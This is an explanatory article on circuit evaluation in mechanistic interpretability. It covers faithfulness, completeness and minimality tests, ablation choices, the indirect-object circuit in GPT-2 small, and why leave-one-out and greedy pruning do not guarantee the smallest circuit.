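# Minimality tests and the trade-off between size and faithfulness in discovered circuits

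## Circuits, knockouts and the three demands made of a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of their work on language models concerns circuits. A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the early circuits largely by hand, and have since written algorithms to automate the search.

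*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out three demands that are still used to check circuits. A circuit should be faithful, meaning that it performs the behaviour about as well as the whole model does; complete, meaning that it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour; and minimal, meaning that it contains nothing unnecessary for the behaviour. A circuit usually becomes more faithful as it grows, but also harder for a person to read.

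### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work deals with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

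Attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) do the adding. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each layer has several heads, which run independently in parallel, and their outputs are summed. MLP layers process the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

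Since the stream is a sum, researchers can split the input of any head or MLP layer into the contributions of everything upstream, and so draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP layers, and an edge carries one node's output into a later node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) points out that every node has an edge to every node downstream of it, however many layers lie between them.

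GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the usual subject of circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. That makes 156 nodes, apart from the input and the output, and 32,491 edges. The edge count is so high partly because a head takes in the stream three times over, as query, key and value, and each of these inputs has its own set of edges. (Query and key determine which positions the head draws on; value determines what it copies from them.)

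The whole graph is the full model, M, and a circuit, C, is a subset of it. Researchers can also divide the graph more finely. Wang and colleagues counted a head separately at each token position. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from features because people find them easier to interpret than neurons. They extracted the features from the model's activations with a second network, a sparse autoencoder. A "component" is any node or edge that one can keep or remove.

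### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

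The circuit they proposed has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Most belong to the circuit only at particular positions in the sentence, so it contains 1.1% of all head and token position pairs. Its main groups of heads match the steps of the procedure. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, so the 1.1% covers only attention heads. Removing all the MLP layers after the first makes the model unable to do the task.

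IOI on GPT-2 small remains a standard test case. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used it alongside subject–verb agreement and a year-comparison task.

### Running a circuit alone

To see what 26 heads can do without the others, researchers have to knock the others out. Deleting a head is not neutral, because later components add up the outputs they receive, so a missing output is equivalent to an output of zero. Every knockout, or ablation, therefore replaces the head's output with a value that researchers have to choose.

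Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is arbitrary, since later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of inputs matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

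Interchange ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one paired, altered input, usually called the corrupted input. It is also called resample ablation, counterfactual ablation or activation patching. Its advantage is that the component produces the replacement value on some input, whereas an average may be a value it never produces. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, relay a geometrical illustration in which a component's outputs all lie on a circle, so their mean lies at the centre, which the component never outputs.

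For a circuit made of edges, Hanna and colleagues spell out the procedure. They first run the model on the corrupted input and store every node's output, z′. Then they run it on the clean input, and assemble the input to each node v from the nodes u that have an edge to it:

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, and z is the output of u in the current run. If the circuit contains every edge, this is an ordinary run on the clean input, and if it contains none, it reproduces the corrupted run. For any circuit in between, clean information can reach the output only along the circuit's edges. *MechRL* (2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning method for pruning GPT-2 small, still uses this kind of run to score its circuits. The same circuit can score quite differently under another kind of ablation, so a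 faithfulness score means little unless the kind of ablation is reported with it.

### Three ways to state faithfulness

Let F(C) be average performance on the task when the model runs with everything outside C ablated. For IOI that is the average logit difference, and F(M), the full model's average, is 3.56. Wang and colleagues stated faithfulness as a plain difference:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26-head circuit, the gap from the full model's score of 3.56 was 0.46, or 13%. This is why the circuit is often said to recover 87% of the model's performance.

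A difference in logits is awkward to compare across tasks, since each task has its own scale. Marks and colleagues instead used a ratio:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen task score, averaged over the data, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A ratio of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a ratio of 1 means it scores the same as the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted the ratio in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because it gives these two values a fixed meaning. The 87% for the IOI circuit is slightly different because it is calculated without subtracting the empty circuit's score. If that score were, hypothetically, 1.0, the ratio for the same 26 heads would be 2.10/2.56, or 82%.

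The ratio is not limited to values between 0 and 1, so it is not strictly a percentage of performance explained. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes an IOI circuit with a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence that invites a wrong first reading) has a ratio of 3.48.

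One reason is that models contain components that lower the score of the right answer, like the negative name movers, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied models of three to four billion parameters that label sentences by following examples in the prompt. They found about two dozen heads that suppress the most recently seen label. Removing those heads nearly tripled the models' margin for the correct label, but left the models biased toward the most recent one.

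A small denominator can also produce strange values. In one example from *Query Circuits* (2025), the full model scored −0.04 on a question and −0.16 on its corrupted version. The denominator was therefore only 0.12, and a circuit that scored 0.10 got a ratio of 2.15. Another circuit in the same comparison got −1.57.

Whether overshooting is a fault depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues distinguish finding components that help performance from finding every component that affects it, for better or worse. Under the second goal, a score of 1.2 is as much an error as 0.8, so Wu and colleagues report the distance from 1.

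KL divergence avoids the problem by comparing the two sets of output probabilities directly. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it for their algorithm ACDC. For each prompt,

KL = Σ p_M(t) · log( p_M(t) / p_C(t) )

where the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary, and p_M and p_C are the probabilities from the full model and from the circuit. The result is 0 if the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, so a circuit gains nothing by beating the model. KL divergence also picks up changes that the logit difference misses. A circuit could keep the gap between "Mary" and "John" at exactly 3.56 while moving much of the probability to "the". The logit difference would then show a perfect match, and the KL divergence would not.

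### Completeness

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is wrong as an account of the model because the model also uses C₂. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy in its backup heads, which take over name-moving when the main name movers are knocked out.

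Their remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still match. A circuit C is complete if, for every subset K of C,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small,

where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the full model without K. In the imaginary model, take C₁ as the circuit and let K be all of C₁. The circuit then has nothing left and fails, while the model carries on with C₂. The gap is large, and C₁ is incomplete.

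Checking every K is infeasible, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets even if each head is treated as a single unit. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that added nodes to K one at a time to widen the gap. Random subsets and whole classes produced only small gaps. The greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score, so the best-known circuit in the field fails the strictest version of the test they proposed for it.

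Many later papers use "completeness" to mean a test that needs less compute, in which they ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and check whether the model can still do the task. Marks and colleagues use this test, as does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), where a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also uses it, on the grounds that sampling too few subsets K gives unreliable answers. The test checks only the case K = C of the original definition. It would detect the missing C₂, but it cannot show whether the circuit and the model respond alike when only part of the circuit is ablated.

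### Minimality, size and the frontier

A circuit could meet both demands and still include components that do nothing. Minimality rules this out by requiring that every component matter to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues score how much each component matters after first removing some other set of components, because a component with a working duplicate looks useless until the duplicate is gone. Other researchers use "minimality" to mean only size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, lists under "minimality" the fraction of the model's edges that a circuit contains, but a circuit that is small by that measure can still include edges that do nothing.

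Circuits need to be small because people study them by reading them, and reading takes time. The full model is trivially faithful to itself and trivially complete, as Miller and colleagues note, but it explains nothing. When Marks and colleagues wanted to annotate a circuit for subject–verb agreement by hand, they set the threshold for inclusion high enough to leave 86 nodes. That circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, which means it recovered about a fifth of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the performance.

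Because size and faithfulness conflict, researchers often compare circuits on both at once. Suppose that three searches on GPT-2 small return three circuits for the same task:

| Edges | Sparsity (share of edges left out) | Faithfulness (ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.70 |
| 300 | 99.1% | 0.90 |
| 500 | 98.5% | 0.85 |

The 300-edge circuit is preferable to the 500-edge circuit because it is both smaller and more faithful. Choosing between the 100-edge and 300-edge circuits depends on how much faithfulness a reader will give up for simplicity. The frontier consists of the circuits for which no other found circuit is both smaller and more faithful. Of these three, the 100-edge and 300-edge circuits are on it. When faithfulness is a ratio, "more faithful" has to mean closer to 1, or a circuit with a ratio above 1 could displace an accurate one. The frontier can also change as new circuits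 are found. For example, a circuit with 90 edges and a ratio of 0.75 would remove the 100-edge circuit from it. Only the full model, with all 32,491 edges and a ratio of exactly 1, is certain to stay on the frontier.

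## Testing whether each component is needed

The simplest way to check a circuit for minimality is to remove one component, measure the change in performance, put the component back and go on to the next. For a component v of a circuit C, the test measures

|F(C∖{v}) − F(C)|

where F is again average performance on the task. A component fails if the change is close to zero. A circuit of 26 heads takes 27 measurements, one for the intact circuit and one for each head, so the test needs very little compute. It goes wrong when a model does the same job in two places.

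### Redundant components look useless

Wang and colleagues showed this with the imaginary model they also used for completeness, in which either of two identical sub-circuits, C₁ or C₂, is enough (a logical OR). Suppose that each is a chain of three heads in which every head needs the output of the one before. Removing any one head breaks its chain, but performance stays the same because the other chain still produces the answer. All six heads therefore fail the test even though the model uses them all, and deleting every head that failed would remove the whole circuit. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, describe a circuit that performs a behaviour redundantly as sufficient but not necessary. C₁ is such a circuit, because C₁ and C₂ can each produce the answer alone.

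Wang and colleagues therefore measure a component's effect after first removing some of the others. By their criterion, a circuit is minimal if for every v in C there is some set K of other components in C for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is high. They call this quantity the minimality score. With an empty K it is the simple test again. In the imaginary model, take v from C₁ and let K be all of C₂. The circuit without K is then C₁ alone, which works, and removing v as well breaks it, so the score is high. The same argument covers the heads in C₂, and the circuit that contains both chains passes, as it should.

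Removing other components first can also hide what a component does. A head that processes another head's output can't do so if K contains that other head. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) may contain an example, in a small transformer with 16 heads that classifies particle jets. The researchers built a six-head circuit by adding heads one at a time, in order of each head's measured effect, and did not run a minimality test. The fifth head, which is in layer 1, raised the classification score (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.909 to 0.947. They conclude that it works only when the four heads added before it are present. But they tried only one order, so the result doesn't show which of the four it depends on. It cannot receive output from two of them, because one is in the same layer and the other is two layers later.

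### The scores for the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues found a set K for each of the 26 heads in their IOI circuit. The table gives seven of the results. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The percentages are shares of the full model's score of 3.56.

| Head | Group | Removed beforehand (K) | Score before removing the head | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
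| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | −1.30 (37%) |
| 5.9 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | −0.74 (21%) |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 (10%) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 (6%) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 (26%) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 (1%) |
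| 11.9 | Backup name mover | All other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 (1%) |

For many of the heads, K is the rest of the head's own group. Head 0.1, tested with the other two duplicate token heads removed, has the highest score of the 26. Head 9.9 is the only one with an empty K, so its score of 0.36 is also its result on the simple test.

Removing head 9.6 when the other two main name movers are already gone raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, even though head 9.6 is a name mover and its removal should lower the score. One possible reason is that the negative name movers subtract less once the main name movers are gone, which Wang and colleagues observed in the full model. Head 9.6 still passes the minimality test because the minimality score depends only on the size of the change, not its direction.

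Head 5.9 is one of four induction heads, which detect the repeated name through a different mechanism from the duplicate token heads. For two of the four, K is the rest of the group. For 5.9 and 5.8, Wang and colleagues instead chose both negative name movers as K. Removing those two heads raised the circuit's score to 4.07, and then removing 5.9 lowered it to 3.33. Their only explanation is that some heads needed "a more careful choice" of K.

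For six of the eight backup heads, K grew by one head at a time. With the three main name movers removed, the circuit scored 2.11. Removing 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 in turn lowered the score to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. Each head's minimality score is the drop when that head is removed, so it depends on the head's place in the order. The other two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, have the lowest minimality scores in the circuit, at 0.04 each.

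The table also disagrees with the paper's text. Since K is empty for head 9.9, its "before" value should be the score of the intact circuit, which makes F(C) 2.62. But in the text, Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model, which implies an F(C) of 3.10. They do not explain the difference. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the circuit changed between drafts, since their conference abstract counts 28 heads and the preprint counts 26. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* gives a third value for the IOI circuit, 4.11, measured with interchange ablation instead of mean ablation. The scores before and after a removal are still comparable if the whole table comes from one set-up. But the difference of 0.48 between 2.62 and 3.10 is larger than the minimality scores of 15 of the 26 heads.

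### How much a pass proves

The minimality criterion is easy to satisfy because each head needs only one suitable K. Each head in a 26-head circuit has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets K, and would pass even if it made a difference under only one of them. A longer search can therefore only help the circuit pass, and Wang and colleagues chose their sets by hand, looking for high scores. Completeness requires the circuit to match the model under every K, so a longer search makes failure more likely.

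Heads 9.0 and 11.9 are the extreme case. Their K removes twelve heads, nearly half the circuit, and the remaining circuit scores 0.45, about an eighth of the full model's score. Both heads pass because they make a small difference to a circuit that has almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues call their selection of the eight backup heads arbitrary and say the exact choice does not change the circuit's behaviour much, so a head can evidently pass even when another could take its place.

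Because the test ignores the direction of the change, harmful components count as needed. The two negative name movers pass because the circuit does better without them, by 0.94 and 0.80. These two heads and 9.6 all qualify by making the answer worse, which is odd if the aim is to explain how the model arrives at the right answer.

The threshold is a convention too. Wang and colleagues call every head's impact nontrivial because the lowest is at least 1% of the full model's score. Five of the backup heads would fail a 5% threshold, and eleven of the 26 heads would fail a 10% threshold. Wang and colleagues do not give scores for heads outside the circuit, which would have shown whether irrelevant heads score below 1%.

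Two components whose effects cancel can also each pass the test, even though the circuit would do as well without the pair. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some circuits that pass all three of Wang and colleagues' tests contain smaller circuits that also pass.

### Leave-one-out tests with a fixed tolerance

Some later researchers have returned to removing one component at a time, and made the test stricter by fixing in advance how much each removal must reduce the circuit's performance. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) did this for a transformer that performs symbolic regression, which means writing a formula to fit numerical data. They looked for the circuits behind individual symbols, such as "sin" and "log".

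They define minimality in two versions. The functional version uses accuracy, which is how often the right symbol is among the model's top k guesses, for k from 1 to 3. The model version uses the score that the network gives the right symbol. Write A for accuracy and S for the average score. A circuit is minimal if, for every component c in it,

|A(M) − A(C∖{c})| ≥ δ for each k (functional version)

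S(M) − S(C∖{c}) ≥ δ (model version)

They set δ to 0.1, which is also the furthest a circuit may fall from the full model and still count as faithful. Every removal therefore has to push the circuit to the edge of the faithful range or beyond. For example, one of their "sin" circuits has 57 components and matches the full model's top-3 accuracy of 1.00, so each removal has to lower that accuracy to 0.90 or less. This threshold is much stricter than 1%, and the test allows no choice of K.

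Both versions compare the circuit after a removal with the full model, whereas Wang and colleagues compare it with the circuit before the removal. This makes the condition easier to meet for less faithful circuits. If a circuit already scores 0.08 below the model, a removal needs to lower the score by only another 0.02. One of the "log" circuits scores 0.21 on unseen equations, against 0.31 for the full model. To two decimal places, that gap equals the tolerance, so even a component that did nothing would meet the condition.

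The two versions can also give different results for a component, because an ablation may lower the right symbol's score without moving it out of the top three. Van Breda and Acar prefer accuracy because they want to explain the model's output, and they report that it gave smaller circuits for most symbols. For "log", however, one kind of ablation gave an accuracy-based circuit with 84 components and a score-based circuit with 47.

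Thirteen of van Breda and Acar's 28 circuits met all three criteria, but minimality did not determine which ones. Their search algorithm, PATCHES, penalises size and finishes by pruning whatever it can, so they treat minimality as guaranteed and leave it out of their results table. The circuits still contain 40–78% of the model's components, so a strict test of each component does not ensure a circuit small enough to read. Van Breda and Acar attribute the size to the model's vocabulary of only about 20 symbols, which they think forces it to spread its computation widely.

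Redundancy is again a problem for leave-one-out tests. In the imaginary OR model, no circuit can pass all three of van Breda and Acar's tests. Their completeness test ablates the circuit and checks that the rest of the model fails at the task. A faithful circuit must contain all of C₁ or all of C₂; suppose it contains C₁. To be complete, it must also contain at least part of C₂, or the rest of the model could still do the task using C₂. But that part can be removed without loss, because C₁ still works, so the circuit is not minimal. The circuit that contains both chains does meet Wang and colleagues' weaker criterion.

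### Pruning until nothing more can go

*Criterion C4 — Minimality*, a page from an online set of criteria for judging mechanistic explanations, turns the leave-one-out test into a procedure. The researcher ablates one component and leaves the others in place. If performance does not fall, the researcher removes that component permanently. The researcher repeats the test on the remaining components until none can be removed without lowering performance.

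The outcome changes if removals are permanent. In the OR model with its two chains of three heads, suppose the researcher starts by removing a head in C₁. Performance does not fall, so the head stays out. The other two heads in the chain now have no effect, so the researcher removes them too. Each head in C₂ is then essential, and the procedure stops. Every head in the resulting circuit matters, but the circuit leaves out half of the mechanism. Starting in C₂ would have produced C₁ instead.

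*Criterion C4* treats the existence of several minimal circuits as a finding about the model's redundancy, with the IOI backup heads as its example. It recommends reporting the circuits and how they are related. However, each pruning run returns only one circuit, so a researcher who prunes in a single order will not learn that others exist.

The page also requires that removing a component reduce performance, so the negative name movers would be pruned even though they pass Wang and colleagues' test. It does not specify how large the reduction must be. Because measurements are noisy, the researcher still has to choose a tolerance, which affects the circuit's size.

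The page's reporting rules are stricter than common practice. Researchers should publish the ablation result for every component, along with the method and metric, and list everything they pruned. If they pruned nothing, they should flag minimality as an open question. The page warns in particular against calling a discovery method's top-ranked components a circuit without ablating each one.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a comparison. They added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times to estimate the effect of removing a presumably useless edge. They then tested whether removing each of the circuit's own edges had a larger effect than 90% of those removals. The IOI circuit and a year-comparison circuit failed, while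 two circuits from toy transformers passed. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the year-comparison circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Because this too is a leave-one-out test, it can count an edge with a working duplicate as unnecessary.

### A circuit in which no single head is needed

All these tests assume that each part of an explanation should matter on its own. Gao and Gao found very few such parts in their circuit for labelling sentences from examples in the prompt. About ninety heads, which they call readers, find the examples in the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels. Heads called brakes suppress the most recent label. Gao and Gao score the model by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as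 the wrong one.

They removed heads one at a time from the otherwise intact model, not from the circuit running alone. In Qwen3-4B, the largest drop from removing any single head was 0.14 nats, and the largest from removing a reader head was 0.09. For comparison, the answer was worth about 1.3 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, 271 of the 288 heads in the layers they tested each changed the margin by at most 0.03 nats when removed.

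Removing heads in groups had much larger effects. Removing 20 readers together lowered Qwen3-4B's margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. Gao and Gao chose the groups on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so the effects are unlikely to be an accident of selection.

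For this reason, they write that their account differs in minimality from a sparse circuit (a short list of heads that each matter). They describe whole populations of heads instead of a minimal set. They identify the direction in the residual stream that a population reads or writes, and check that it matters more than random directions do.

They attribute the large populations to each head's weak output. A head's direct contribution to the margin depends on how much it attends to the relevant labels and how strongly its output moves the logits. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. No single head can therefore carry the answer, but each may still matter. If seven heads contributed 0.19 nats each, removing any one of them would lower the margin by 0.19 nats.

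Whether the readers count as needed depends a good deal on the threshold. The strongest reader's 0.09 nats is about 7% of 1.3 nats. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 in the IOI circuit passed with 1%, and only after Wang and colleagues had removed twelve other heads. If 1% is enough, the strongest readers would pass with nothing else removed.

Gao and Gao acknowledge that Wang and colleagues' criterion is weaker than the one they applied, because it counts a head as necessary even if the head matters only after others are removed. They also acknowledge that they have not run that test, but their group result gives some idea of the outcome. The effects of removing the twenty readers one after another would add up to 0.74 nats. The average effect would be 0.037 nats, or nearly 3% of 1.3 nats, whatever the order. At least some readers would therefore clear a 1% threshold, though not necessarily all of them.

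The conditional test would also help distinguish two reasons why removing one reader has so little effect. If the readers are duplicates, as in the OR model, a reader's score should rise sharply once the others are removed. If each adds a small amount to a sum, its score should stay about the same. A different experiment counts against simple duplication. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers, which reduced performance by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four shrank the drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying by eight made it worse. They conclude that the seventeen carry information that the other three lack.

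## Why passing the test does not make a circuit the smallest

Redundancy makes components that a model uses look useless. Conversely, every component of a circuit can pass a one-at-a-time test even though a group of them contributes nothing. This happens when the components in the group cancel each other out, so removing just one of them does damage.

### Two nodes that cancel

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives an example with three nodes whose outputs the model adds together. Node A does the task perfectly by itself. The other two nodes ignore the input and always output −1 and +1, respectively. The example uses zero ablation, and performance F is 1 if the circuit does the task and 0 if it doesn't.

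| Circuit | Sum of the outputs | F |
|---|---|---|
| {A, −1, +1} | A | 1 |
| {A, −1} | A − 1 | 0 |
| {A, +1} | A + 1 | 0 |
| {−1, +1} | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | A | 1 |

Removing any one node from {A, −1, +1} lowers F from 1 to 0, the largest drop possible. All three nodes therefore pass a leave-one-out test at any tolerance, and they pass Wang and colleagues' minimality test with an empty K. The circuit is also faithful and complete, since it is the whole model. Yet {A} is just as faithful with a third of the nodes. If the outputs of −1 and +1 cancelled imperfectly, leaving a little noise, the three-node circuit would still pass, and {A} would be smaller and more faithful.

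The example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would leave the output of each constant node unchanged, so both nodes would correctly fail the test. But the problem returns if one node outputs a number h that varies with the input and the other outputs −h. Replacing only one of them with its average leaves an error in the sum, while replacing both leaves none. The same is true of interchange ablation.

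Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should calculate the minimality score for every subset of a circuit instead of every node.

### The result depends on how finely one divides the model

Suppose a researcher treats −1 and +1 as a single node, O. The model computes the same thing as before, but O always outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing. O therefore fails the test, and the circuit {A, O} is not minimal. Splitting O back into −1 and +1 makes the circuit pass. Niels and Iván find this backwards, because a finer division should reveal more unnecessary parts.

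They also describe a finer division that has the opposite result. A new node, Σ, adds −1 and +1 and sends the total to the output. Removing Σ has the same effect as removing both constants, so F stays at 1, and Niels and Iván count Σ as unnecessary. This is right for a leave-one-out test but not under Wang and colleagues' criterion, which allows any K. If K contains only −1, the circuit without K fails because +1 is left over. Removing Σ as well stops the +1 from reaching the output, so F rises from 0 to 1 and Σ passes with the highest possible score.

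Whether a circuit is minimal can depend on the level of detail researchers choose. A circuit that is minimal when its components are whole attention heads may not be minimal when they are edges.

### Four grades of minimality

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define four grades of minimality. They start from a yes-or-no criterion, Φ(C), which is true if the circuit C is faithful by the researcher's chosen standard, such as a KL divergence below some threshold. The full model always meets the criterion, and they assume the empty circuit does not.

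- A circuit C is **quasi-minimal** if Φ(C) is true and Φ(C∖{v}) is false for at least one component v in C.
- It is **locally minimal** if Φ(C) is true and Φ(C∖{v}) is false for every component v in C.
- It is **subset-minimal** if Φ(C) is true and Φ(C∖S) is false for every non-empty group S of components in C.
- It is a **smallest circuit** if Φ(C) is true and no faithful circuit in the model has fewer components. Hadad and colleagues call this "cardinally minimal".

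Each grade includes the requirements of the grades before it. One of their toy networks can separate all four. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = 0

Two equal outputs cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ for every input.

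| Circuit | Highest grade | Why it gets no higher |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | Removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ does not |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Locally minimal | Removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough |
| {v₂, v₄} | Subset-minimal | {v₁} is smaller |
| {v₁} | Smallest | |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is locally minimal, because removing any one component changes the output, although Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

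Niels and Iván's {A, −1, +1} is also locally minimal but not subset-minimal. A leave-one-out test like van Breda and Acar's can show at most that a circuit is locally minimal. Wang and colleagues' criterion requires even less, because it allows a free choice of K.

### When testing one component at a time is enough

Locally minimal and subset-minimal circuits are the same if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity.

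To see why, suppose that C is locally minimal but contains a smaller faithful circuit, C′. Pick a component v that is in C but not in C′. The circuit C∖{v} still contains all of C′, so by monotonicity it is faithful. This contradicts the assumption that C is locally minimal, so C′ cannot exist, and C is subset-minimal. Conversely, every subset-minimal circuit is locally minimal, because removing a single component is a special case of removing a group.

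A circuit that passes the test may not be the smallest, even under monotonicity (extra components never hurt). Suppose a model can do a task with component A alone or with B and C together. The circuit {B, C} is subset-minimal because neither B nor C is enough alone, but {A} is smaller.

Real models violate monotonicity because some components, such as the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. With both negative name movers removed, the IOI circuit scores 4.07, and putting one of them, head 10.7, back lowers the score to 3.13. If a circuit counts as faithful at 90% of the full model's score, or 3.20, adding head 10.7 makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Also penalising scores above the model's does not restore monotonicity, because a circuit may leave out one helpful and one harmful component whose effects balance, and adding back only one would upset the balance.

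Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity with a stricter criterion. The circuit must match the model on every input in some continuous range, whatever values the ablated components take. Those values come from running the full model on any input in a second range, which must include the first. An ablated component's possible values therefore include its true value on the current input. Moving the component into the circuit fixes it at that true value, which only removes possibilities, so the worst-case error cannot grow.

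The proof also assumes that any combination of the components' possible values can occur together. The nodes h and −h break this assumption, since their outputs always add up to zero. Neurons that share inputs are unlikely to satisfy it exactly either.

### Greedy search

Greedy search prunes the full model in the same way as *Criterion C4*, with Φ as the test. A single pass tests each of the model's n components once, in a fixed order, so it takes n evaluations. If the criterion is monotonic, the pass returns a subset-minimal circuit, because any component it kept was essential to a larger circuit and is therefore also essential to the smaller circuit that remains.

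Without monotonicity, a single pass may not even reach a locally minimal circuit. Suppose component A does the task, N adds an error to the answer, and R only switches N off. If the search tests R first, it keeps R, because removing it would let N spoil the answer. It then removes N. R now has no effect, but the search doesn't test it again. Testing N first would have removed both. Hadad and colleagues work backwards from the output, which is the right order here because R acts on N and so comes before it in the network.

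The exhaustive version repeats the pass until one removes nothing. The result is locally minimal because the last pass tested every remaining component and removed none. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, so the search takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 evaluations.

Repeated passes still can't remove components that have to go together. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that computes

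ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, and each term comes from its own node. For x between 0 and 1, the network outputs x, and the third node alone would do the same. But removing any single node changes the output, so greedy search removes nothing. Hadad and colleagues then add more cancelling pairs, as many as they like, and the search keeps them all. There is therefore no limit to how much larger its result can be than the smallest circuit.

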